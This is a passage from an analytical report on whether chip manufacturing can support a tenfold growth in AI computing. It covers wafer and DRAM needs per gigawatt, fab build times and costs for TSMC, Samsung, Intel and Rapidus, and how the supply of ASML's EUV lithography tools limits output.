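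### The same tenfold with better chips

Those figures are for ten times the gigawatts, but ten times the computing would need fewer if chips become more efficient. Dylan Patel says the accelerators that companies were installing in 2026 deliver 3 to 5 times as much performance per watt as the previous generation. If the next generation improves as much, ten times the computing would need only 60 to 100 gigawatts a year.

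His range reflects useful performance on AI models. Raw arithmetic can improve much less, as it did from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, when 8-bit operations per watt rose only by a factor of 1.25. The next table includes that case. It assumes that every gigawatt still needs as many wafers as a gigawatt of Rubin, and uses present capacities of 175,000 N3 wafers and 2 million DRAM wafers a month.

| Gain in performance per watt | Gigawatts a year for ten times the computing | N3 wafers as a multiple of present capacity | DRAM wafers as a multiple of present capacity |
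|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.25 times | 240 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 100 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 times | 60 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

With a three- to fivefold gain, AI alone would need 1.6 to 2.6 times today's N3 capacity, but less than today's DRAM capacity. If all other buyers keep the DRAM wafers they have now, total DRAM capacity must grow by about 21 percent with the fivefold gain or 50 percent with the threefold gain. At the 4.8 percent annual growth that SEMI's director expects, that would take about four or nine years, respectively.

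Performance per watt is an imperfect guide to performance per wafer because designers can also run each die at higher power. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.8, while performance per unit of silicon more than tripled. A company short of wafers would benefit from the extra performance per wafer if it had enough electricity.

### What could raise the number of wafers

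If a gigawatt comes to need more wafers, the most likely reason is more memory per chip. Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Nvidia planned to give it four large dies instead of two, so HBM per die would double. HBM takes up about 60 percent of the DRAM wafer area in a Rubin rack. If power rises in proportion to the number of dies, doubling the HBM per die would increase the DRAM needed per gigawatt from 170,000 wafers to about 272,000. At 300 gigawatts a year, that would be 6.8 million wafers a month, more than three times present capacity.

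The actual increase could be larger or smaller. Chiam and colleagues expected HBM4E, the type planned for Rubin Ultra, to take even more wafer area per gigabyte than HBM4. But the lower-memory versions Nvidia was testing in August 2026 would avoid much of the increase.

Supporting chips already take a large part of the N3 supply. SemiAnalysis's estimate for phone wafers implies about 6.4 Rubin GPUs per N3 wafer, so 55,000 wafers supply about 350,000 GPUs. With the yield assumed earlier, the 700,000 large dies in those GPUs need only about 26,000 wafers, close to Bernstein's figure for GPUs and CPUs. The other 29,000 wafers presumably go to supporting chips, including those that drive optical cables, and to losses that the simple yield formula leaves out. If designers connect more GPUs more tightly, or AI agents need more CPUs, supporting chips will need more wafers even if the GPUs do not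 change.

Yield can raise or lower the number of wafers needed. The earlier calculation assumed 0.1 defects per square centimeter. The table shows how many wafers it would take to make the GPU dies for one gigawatt at other defect densities.

| Defects per square centimeter | Good large dies per wafer | Wafers for 700,000 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41 | 17,000 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 26,000 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 57,000 |

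Large dies are therefore a risky first product for a new process. A designer that moved to N2 while defects were still common could lose more good dies to those defects than it gained from the smaller transistors. Phone chips are small, which is one reason they are usually the first chips made on a new process.

### What could lower it

Memory makers, like processor makers, can fit more on each wafer by moving to a newer process. According to SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania*, Samsung's 1c DRAM process stores about 70 percent more bits per wafer than its 1a process, two generations older. If the same gain applied to all the memory in a gigawatt of Rubin systems, the number of wafers needed would fall from 170,000 to 100,000. The gain still available is smaller because memory makers have already moved some production past 1a.

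Denser memory could let AI keep growing while the number of memory wafers barely changes. SEMI expects memory makers to spend $57 billion on 300 mm fab equipment in 2027 but to raise capacity only from 4.1 to 4.2 million wafers a month. Some of that money goes into converting existing lines, which yields more bits with few extra wafers.

Processor capacity is growing much faster than DRAM capacity. TSMC expects its combined capacity for N2 and A16, the node after it, to grow 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, according to index.vn's *TSMC raises global chip market forecast to $1.5 trillion*. That would nearly triple it in two years. At the rate SEMI's director expects, DRAM capacity would grow about 10 percent over the same period. Unless memory makers add capacity faster, the extra memory for AI will have to come mainly from denser chips and from wafers now used for other customers.

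## What does it take to build a new fab?

A leading-edge fab usually takes three to five years to build and bring to full output, and it costs $20 billion or more. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that building a fab takes two to three years and that raising its output takes one or two more. On that schedule, a fab started in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

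The wait is longer if the manufacturing process is also new. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years in total.

### From empty land to working chips

The table gives approximate durations, based on recent projects. Some stages overlap.

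| Stage | Usual duration |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 months to several years |
| Building and cleanroom | 12 to 24 months |
| Power and water connections | Alongside the building work, or longer |
| First tools delivered and installed | 6 to 12 months |
| Qualification | 3 to 6 months |
| Rise to full output | 12 to 24 months |

The first stage, before construction begins, varies most. Taiwan's science parks offer chipmakers prepared land with utilities nearby. In South Korea, SK Hynix chose a site in Yongin in February 2019 but did not start building its first fab there until February 2025, after disputes over land, water and power. Micron announced a fab in New York State in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a long environmental review.

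The building has to keep out dust and vibration. Lithography tools align patterns to within a few nanometers, so they stand on thick concrete floors that barely move. In the cleanroom, fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through holes in the floor. The pumps, pipes and power supplies are on the level below. Each phase of Fab 18, TSMC's main N5 and N3 site in Tainan, has 58,000 square meters of cleanroom, about the area of eight soccer fields.

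John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2021 that fabs begun worldwide since 1990 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to first production. In the United States, the average for the 2010s was 918 days. His sample includes many fabs simpler than today's leading-edge ones, and first production comes well before full output.

Power and water can delay a fab even when the building is ready. CNBC reported in 2024 that each day TSMC's first Arizona fab needed 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 120 megawatts, and about 18 million liters of water. A treatment plant has to remove almost every mineral and particle from the water that rinses the wafers, because any residue could ruin a chip. New fabs also strain the electricity grid in Taiwan, which is phasing out nuclear power, according to techsoda's *TSMC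 Q1 Earnings*.

Intel says a typical advanced fab has about 1,200 process tools. Technicians connect each one to power, gases, chemicals, water and exhaust lines, then calibrate it. Chipmakers order tools a year or more ahead, but suppliers can still run late. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips because toolmakers lacked components. A month later, TSMC said it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans purchases with suppliers well in advance.

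The next step is qualification, in which engineers run test wafers until the line gives consistent results, and each customer checks that its own designs work when made there. A wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, so engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of changing an early step.

Output then rises as the company installs more tools and yields improve. Suppose a fab's output rises steadily from zero to its full capacity of 50,000 wafers a month over 18 months. It makes 450,000 wafers in that time, half of what it would make at full capacity. If defects also fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimeter, the number of good large AI dies per wafer rises from about 12 to 27. Over the 18 months, the fab makes about 41 percent as many good dies as it would at full capacity and the final yield. A fab that copies a mature process from another site can start with higher yields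 and lose less output.

### Why a data center takes less time

A data center is mostly a large building with electrical equipment and cooling. It has no cleanroom, its servers arrive assembled and tested, and the owner can open one hall while workers finish the next. It also does not need the year or two that a fab spends raising yields and output. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 GPUs in a disused factory in Memphis.

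Build times of less than a year usually leave out the wait for electricity. Patel says that a large part of Google's roughly $180 billion in 2026 capital spending went to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and to data centers for 2027. According to techsoda, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman has said that some buyers of power transformers must wait until 2029, and that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of announced US data center capacity were under construction.

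Even so, a cloud company with power and land can respond to a jump in demand within about a year, while a chipmaker that starts a fab in response to the same jump will deliver most of the additional chips three to five years later.

### What a fab costs

IBS, a chip consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that a fab making 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion for a 3-nanometer process and $28 billion for a 2-nanometer one. That is $400 million and $560 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. Equipment is usually 70 to 80 percent of the cost, so the 3-nanometer fab would need about $15 billion for equipment and $5 billion for the building and its utilities. It would make 600,000 wafers a year, enough N3 chips for about 11 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems by Patel's estimate.

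TSMC's own announcements give a wide range. The table converts the company's planned annual output to wafers a month where necessary.

| TSMC plan | Investment | Wafers a month | Cost per thousand wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first three phases of Fab 18 (2018) | Over $17 billion | Over 83,000 | About $0.2 billion |
| Arizona, one fab (2020) | $12 billion | 20,000 | $0.6 billion |
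| Arizona, two fabs (2022) | $40 billion | Over 50,000 | About $0.8 billion |

The Tainan figure is for N5, which needs fewer steps than N3. It also proved too low for the later phases. By the end of 2022, TSMC expected to spend more than NT$1.86 trillion on eight phases, or about $7.6 billion per phase, compared with $5.7 billion in the 2018 plan.

Most of the cost difference between fabs in Taiwan and Arizona probably comes from the buildings. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in January 2023 that buildings and utilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States. Tools cost about the same everywhere. A $20 billion fab with $5 billion of buildings would then cost $35 to $40 billion in the United States, or $0.7 to $0.8 billion per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. That is close to TSMC's 2022 figure for Arizona.

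Buildings take a larger share of spending when a company is starting many fabs at once, because it pays for them before it buys the tools. Buildings made up 47 percent of the budgets that TSMC's board approved in 2024 and 2025, according to a Bank of America analysis summarized in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元* (謝, 2026). The share fell to 35 percent in the 12 months to August 2026, which suggests that TSMC had begun equipping its new buildings.

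### Arizona compared with Taiwan

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying that too few workers in the area knew how to install equipment in a fab. It recovered some of the lost time and reached volume production in late 2024. The table compares that fab with the first phase of Fab 18.

| | Tainan, Fab 18 phase 1 | Arizona, first fab |
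|---|---|---|
| Process at opening | N5 | N4, a variant of N5 |
| Start of construction | January 2018 | April 2021 |
| First tools | Early 2019 (planned) | Late 2022 |
| Volume production | By April 2020 | Late 2024 |
| Construction to volume production | About 27 months | About 43 months |
| Average cost per phase or fab at the site | $7.6 billion | About $22 billion |
| Average staff per phase or fab at the site | About 1,400 | About 2,000 |

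The Arizona averages come from TSMC's plan to spend $65 billion on three fabs and the 6,000 jobs that Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) reports for those fabs.

In a speech in January 2025, Wei blamed permits for much of the delay. He said every step in Arizona needed one and the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Local rules did not cover some of what a fab does, so TSMC had to help write about 18,000 new ones, which cost $35 million. It also shipped some chemicals from Taiwan because that was cheaper than buying them locally.

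A company can build a fab quickly abroad. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to mass production in December 2024, with crews working around the clock. However, that fab uses older processes, which are easier to install.

A finished fab building can still be about two years from volume production. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by July 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *TSMC surges on AI chip demand*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that tools would start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The company had first planned to start in 2026, then in 2028, and moved the date forward after American customers pressed for more chips, Focus Taiwan reported.

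TSMC's Arizona fab had sales of NT$45 billion (about $1.4 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, about 4 percent of the company's total, according to 謝. If the fab earns between $17,500 and $20,000 a wafer, it makes roughly 24,000 to 27,000 wafers a month. TSMC eventually wants the site to be a "gigafab" cluster, its term for sites that make at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

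Apple is the largest customer. It expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If those chips average 100 mm², they need about 15,000 wafers a month, more than half of the estimated output. TSMC also makes Blackwell dies there for Nvidia, but it only began early work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Until a US plant can do the packaging, the wafers have to be shipped to Asia.

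TSMC's Arizona site is becoming profitable, although TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that its profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third. Bank of America estimates that without subsidies the site lost 90 cents for every dollar of sales in 2025 but earned 38 cents in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC as a whole earned about 50 cents. An American fab can therefore make money despite higher costs when customers are short of chips. 张 reported that TSMC still expects its overseas fabs to lower the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years.

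### TSMC's present expansion

Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under way. The company plans 13 for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. The table lists the advanced-node projects for which TSMC has given dates or begun work.

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, several phases | N2 family | Began in late 2025; yearly capacity to more than double in 2027 |
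| Tainan, first additional fab | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second additional fab | N3 | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | N3 | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth and fifth fabs | N2 or newer | No date |

The third Arizona fab is due to receive its first tools in September 2027, according to Chen. Focus Taiwan reported in January that installation there would begin in 2026, so either the schedule slipped or the report confused the third fab with the second. In July TSMC was preparing the site for the fourth fab, and it broke ground on the fifth on December 4.

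TSMC told Reuters that its Arizona investment was still $265 billion, GeekRadar reported, although President Trump put it at $365 billion at the December ceremony. Of the $265 billion, $165 billion is for six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. TSMC added the other $100 billion in July for "four or more" plants, without giving a schedule. If the total pays for 12 plants, each costs about $22 billion, the same as the average for the first three. The site now covers 2,000 acres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

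TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 to $56 billion and raised it in July to $60 to $64 billion. It spent $101 billion in the previous three years combined. About 70 to 80 percent of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes, and 10 to 20 percent is for packaging, testing, masks and other items. Most of the rest is for specialty chips. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters, so it must spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth to reach the bottom of its range.

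At IBS's costs per wafer, three-quarters of a $62 billion budget would pay for about 80,000 to 115,000 wafers a month of new N2 or N3 capacity. That is about a fifth of the 470,000 a month that TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 lines should make at the end of 2026. The estimate is rough because some of the money goes to developing new processes and converting old lines, and some goes to Arizona, where it buys less capacity.

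TSMC has not given a spending figure for 2027, saying only that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Analysts forecast an average of $75 billion for 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张.

Board approvals point toward the higher forecasts. TSMC's directors approved $29.4 billion in August, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026), and another $40.9 billion in November, according to 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张*. Together these exceed the 2026 budget, but the November approval also covers research equipment and leased assets for 2027, and companies often spend approved money over several years. Capacity usually follows approval by one to two years.

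### Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and Terafab

Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. The building was nearly finished by early 2025, but Samsung had put off buying tools because it had too few customers. A $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in July 2025 gave it a reason to go ahead, and in January 2026 Samsung said it would start operating the fab that year. It was still only planning a second fab on the site.

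Intel broke ground on a leading-edge fab in Arizona in September 2021, and by October 2025 it was making chips there in volume with 18A, its most advanced process. In 2022 it announced two fabs in Ohio, with production due in 2025, but it now expects the first to open in 2030 or 2031. In July 2025 it canceled a planned fab in Germany before construction had begun.

Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports, started building its fab in Hokkaido in September 2023. It began running a pilot line in April 2025 and produced its first 2-nanometer test transistors that summer. It aims for mass production in 2027, but it has never made chips in volume, so how fast it will increase production is harder to predict than for TSMC.

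Terafab, Musk's plan for a terawatt of AI chips a year, was still at an early stage in October 2026. When an analyst asked Wei about it that April, he replied that there were "no shortcuts". In October he said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the project's capacity, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used. Bernstein's low estimate is that the full plan would need capacity for 7 million wafers a month. Even at $0.2 billion per thousand wafers a month, the cost of TSMC's cheapest plan above, that capacity would cost $1.4 trillion.

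TSMC is considering a site of its own in Texas. It has sent a team to assess the location but has not committed to building there.

### New memory fabs

Memory makers have several large projects under way, but few will add much output before 2027. The dates below are targets the companies gave in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Project | Progress at that time | First output |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | Cleanroom open, tools arriving | 2026 |
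| SK Hynix, first Yongin fab, South Korea | Under construction | 2027 |
| Micron, first new Idaho fab | Under construction | Mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Existing building, purchase agreed | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Construction restarted | 2028 |
| Micron, second new Idaho fab | Planned | End of 2028 |
| Micron, first New York fab | Ground broken | 2030 |

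Buying an existing cleanroom can save a chipmaker years. Micron agreed to pay $1.8 billion for a fab in Taiwan owned by the chipmaker Powerchip, and expected significant DRAM output from it about a year and a half later. Micron's New York fab will take more than seven years from announcement to first output. But few existing cleanrooms are for sale, and a buyer still has to install its own tools.

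SK Hynix also saved time by building M15X next to an existing fab. The company decided on the project in April 2024 and opened the cleanroom 18 months later.

### Engineers and construction workers

Fabs need specialized construction crews. Welders join thousands of gas and chemical pipes that must not leak or shed particles, and electricians and pipefitters connect tools that cost millions of dollars each. TSMC expects its Arizona expansion to create more than 40,000 construction jobs over several years, according to Evertiq. Focal News reported that about 30,000 construction workers have already worked on the project. New data centers and Intel's fab on the other side of Phoenix need many of the same trades.

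In 2023 TSMC asked for visas to bring about 500 more experienced workers from Taiwan to Arizona. Local unions objected that the company was using a supposed skills shortage to hire cheaper foreign labor, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. The dispute makes it hard to say how much of the delay in Arizona came from a lack of skilled workers and how much from poor planning or management.

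Once construction ends, the fab needs technicians to maintain tools and engineers to find the causes of defects. TSMC sent many of its first American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. The New York Times reported in 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. Bloomberg reported that early trials in Arizona, which used a mature process, had yields about 4 percentage points higher than those at comparable Taiwanese fabs.

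Staffing will get harder as the site grows. TSMC expects more than 18,000 people to work there eventually, several times as many as now. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2023 that US chip companies would create 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might be unable to fill 67,000 of those jobs, including about 26,000 for technicians. TSMC's experience suggests that the shortage is real, though the trade association has a reason to stress it because it wants government money for training.

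### What subsidies pay for

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants and other support for chip manufacturing. The table shows the largest grants to leading-edge and memory companies, as the Commerce Department finalized them in late 2024.

| Company | Grant | Investment it supported | Grant as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | About $90 billion | 9% |
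| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | About $50 billion | 12% |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 13% |

In August 2025 the US government exchanged the unpaid part of Intel's support for shares, which gave it about 10 percent of the company.

A tax credit is worth more than the grants. The 2022 law let companies recover 25 percent of what they spent on fabs and equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. On a $20 billion fab, the higher rate is worth up to $7 billion, compared with about $2 billion from a grant at TSMC's rate. To qualify, companies must still begin construction by the end of 2026, the deadline set in the 2022 law. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before that deadline.

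Tariffs provide a further incentive. Under a trade agreement announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies that build fabs in the United States can import a limited number of chips without paying special semiconductor tariffs. The limit depends on the capacity they are building.

Other governments pay a larger share. Japan offered TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion, about $8 billion, for its two Kumamoto fabs, which the company expected to cost a little over $20 billion. Rapidus depends mainly on public money.

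Subsidies can make an expensive location competitive, but they have not kept projects on schedule. Intel delayed its Ohio fabs and Samsung its Texas fab despite their grants. Applying for federal money could add an environmental review until Congress exempted many chip projects in October 2024. TSMC started its first Arizona fab more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law, and it pledged another $200 billion in 2025 and 2026 without new grants.

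## How far does the supply of lithography machines limit output?

Dylan Patel estimates that by the end of 2030, the world's EUV tools could print enough wafers for about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else. Companies are adding about 30 gigawatts in 2026. Patel expects lithography to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. Reasonable changes to his assumptions give estimates from about 50 to 280 gigawatts a year, and ASML now plans to build tools faster than he forecast.

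### How an EUV tool prints a wafer

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in the best older tools. ASML's tools make EUV light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, the droplets are each about 25 thousandths of a millimeter across and travel at 70 meters a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. The tool repeats this 50,000 times a second. The second pulse can knock up to 13 electrons off a tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

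Almost everything absorbs EUV light, even air, according to *What EUV lithography is* by TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers, each a few nanometers thick, and reflects at most about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, at most about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left.

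The mask is also a mirror, and its pattern is four times the final size. A narrow strip of light sweeps across the mask as the mask and wafer move in opposite directions, printing one 26-by-33 mm field. The tool repeats this dozens of times per wafer, and according to Patel, the moving tables accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Each layer must line up with the ones below it to within about 3 nanometers, so the error in each moving part must be even smaller.

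The tool's scanning speed depends partly on how much light reaches the wafer. ASML is developing a source that uses 100,000 droplets a second and hits each one with three laser pulses, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Patel expects the source's power to rise from 500 watts to 1,000. Output per hour will rise by a smaller percentage, because a brighter source doesn't speed up loading and aligning the wafers.

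### Why ASML and Zeiss cannot expand quickly

An EUV tool costs $300 to $400 million. The light source comes from San Diego, the table that moves the mask from Connecticut, and the wafer table and optics from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months putting it back together.

The optics are probably the hardest part to make in larger numbers. ASML's only optics supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor division of the German company Zeiss. ASML has owned a minority stake in the division since 2016. James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, reported that ASML said in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits its production.

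Patel estimates that each tool has about 18 mirrors, so 65 tools a year need about 1,200 mirrors. Zeiss says that if one of its EUV mirrors were the size of Germany, the highest bump would be a tenth of a millimeter. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and a new employee can't learn it quickly.

Lithography equipment makers take as long as chipmakers to put up new buildings. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion of its main site in Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into the first new building, which contains offices, in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). The full expansion adds about 25,000 square meters for production and related work. Zeiss is also building a factory in Wetzlar. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. If the campus takes as long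 as Zeiss's first building, it will open in late 2030.

Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor division, told Bloomberg that he was confident Zeiss could meet ASML's demand and could expand further if necessary, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). Two months later, ASML said that it could not fully meet its customers' demand in 2027 and 2028. Both statements may be true, since Zeiss could deliver everything ASML had ordered and chipmakers could still get fewer machines than they want.

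More money would help, but slowly. In a later interview, Patel said giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would change his forecast, provided someone did the same for every other company in the supply chain. He did not expect that to happen within the next two years.

### From exposures to gigawatts

Patel's calculation starts with the number of times a wafer has to pass through an EUV tool. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin systems, the N3 chips alone require

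55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV exposures

where one exposure means printing one layer on a whole wafer. Adding the N5 and memory wafers brings the total to about 2 million. Patel does not break down the other 0.9 million. If an N5 wafer takes about 14 exposures, the 6,000 N5 wafers in a gigawatt account for 84,000, and the 170,000 DRAM wafers must take nearly five each.

He assumes that a tool prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year it makes

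75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 shows that producing one gigawatt a year takes 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Those tools cost about $1.2 billion, and the data center costs about $50 billion. Even if the full price of the tools were charged to the first gigawatt, doubling that price would add only 2.4 percent to the gigawatt's cost.

The last step is to count the tools. Patel expects deliveries of 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until they reach 100 in 2030. Filling in the missing years evenly and adding the 275 or so tools already installed gives about 705. Then

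700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

This estimate really applies to 2031, because tools that arrive during 2030 will work for only part of that year, and chipmakers need months to install them. About 605 tools would be in place at the start of 2030, enough for 173 gigawatts. The calculation also assumes that chipmakers retire no tools, though the oldest are already about ten years old.

Patel's assumption of 75 wafers an hour looks low beside ASML's specifications. ASML advertises up to 220 an hour for its NXE:3800E, but at a light dose below what many layers need. TSMC's production offers a rough check. In mid-2026 it was making about 165,000 N3 wafers and 200,000 N5 wafers a month, which would take about 73 million exposures a year. At Patel's rate, TSMC would need 124 tools for both nodes. That would leave the other 150 or so for N2, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers, which is believable.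 At 220 wafers an hour, TSMC would need only 42 tools, and it would be hard to explain why chipmakers are so eager to buy more.

### How much the answer moves

The whole calculation fits in one line:

gigawatts a year = tools × wafers per hour × hours worked × AI's share ÷ exposures per gigawatt

The table keeps the number of tools at 700 and changes the other assumptions. The result in the first row is slightly above 200 gigawatts because it is based on 3.4 tools per gigawatt instead of 3.5.

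| Change to Patel's assumptions | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 50 wafers an hour | 138 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
| 1.5 million exposures per gigawatt | 276 |
| 3 million exposures per gigawatt | 138 |
| AI gets half of the tools' output | 103 |
| AI gets a quarter | 52 |
| 100 wafers an hour, 1.5 million exposures, AI gets three-quarters | 276 |
| 50 wafers an hour, 3 million exposures, AI gets half | 46 |

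Throughput is more likely to rise than fall. Patel said he ignored improvements in speed to keep his calculation simple, but the tools' capabilities have more than doubled since the first models. Chipmakers can also upgrade the tools they have. ASML's sales of service and upgrades were €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 30 percent of its total sales, and the company was expanding its range of upgrades.

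The number of exposures per gigawatt will probably rise too, which would cancel some of that gain. ASML said in a press conference on its 2025 results that its main customers were using EUV for more layers (AllMind, *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*). Memory makers have the most room to increase their use of EUV. Micron introduced it only with the DRAM process it launched in 2025, and makes its HBM4 on an older process without it. The figure of five exposures per DRAM wafer is therefore too high for some of today's memory. If Rubin Ultra needs 272,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, as calculated earlier for a chip with twice as much HBM per die, the total would rise to about 2.5 million exposures per gigawatt, and the 700 tools could supply about 166 gigawatts.

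A newer type of EUV tool, called High NA, has larger optics that print finer lines, so it can sometimes do in one exposure what an ordinary EUV tool does in two or more. Intel has begun using it in volume production for some layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). However, Intel can also print those layers with ordinary EUV, and both types of tool depend on Zeiss for their optics.

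AI's share is the most important of the three, and it depends on what other buyers will pay. If all 30 gigawatts of AI capacity added in 2026 were Rubin, the chips would occupy about 105 EUV tools, or 38 percent of the 275 installed. The real share is probably lower because many of the chips use N5, which takes fewer exposures. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use most of the rest. EUV therefore does not yet set a hard limit on AI, because buyers of AI chips could still outbid other users for tool time, as they have for N3 wafers. EUV supply would start to limit AI output as AI's share approached the point where other buyers refused to give up more.

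### ASML's plans for new tools

In July 2026, after Patel made his forecast, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at about 65 ordinary EUV tools. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30 percent for 2028.

| Year | Patel's forecast | ASML's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | Between 80 and 100 | About 110, under study in July |
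| 2030 | 100 | No figure |

ASML's figures leave out High NA tools, and a few of those would bring the 2026 total close to Patel's 70. For later years his forecast looks too low. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) describes the increases for both years as a pledge, which is firmer than ASML's own wording for 2028. But JPMorgan analysts said after meeting ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, that the company was looking for ways to make more than 110 tools in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

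By October, ASML was looking for still more capacity, especially from 2028 on, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

ASML has also done better than its own forecasts. In April 2026 it expected sales of €36 to €40 billion for the year, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. heise online's *Lithography systems* explained that ASML could increase production only gradually because of suppliers such as Zeiss and TRUMPF. In October ASML expected sales of €44 to €45 billion. Some of the increase came from services and upgrades, so the higher forecast does not prove that ASML can build machines that much faster.

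In the later interview, Patel still thought 100 tools was roughly right for 2030, and said that people at Zeiss had only recently accepted that they needed to make enough mirrors for that many. If ASML makes 110 in 2028, his forecast will have been two years too late. It could still turn out right if Zeiss falls behind, since ASML might then deliver fewer tools than its planned capacity.

The disagreement has a limited effect on how many tools chipmakers will have in 2030, because faster production takes years to raise the total by much. About half of the tools they will have by then are already installed or due by the end of 2027. If ASML makes 65 tools in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, chipmakers will have about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year. That is only 7 percent more tools than in Patel's forecast. If deliveries instead keep growing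 30 percent a year through 2030, the total comes to about 860 tools, enough for 246 gigawatts a year.

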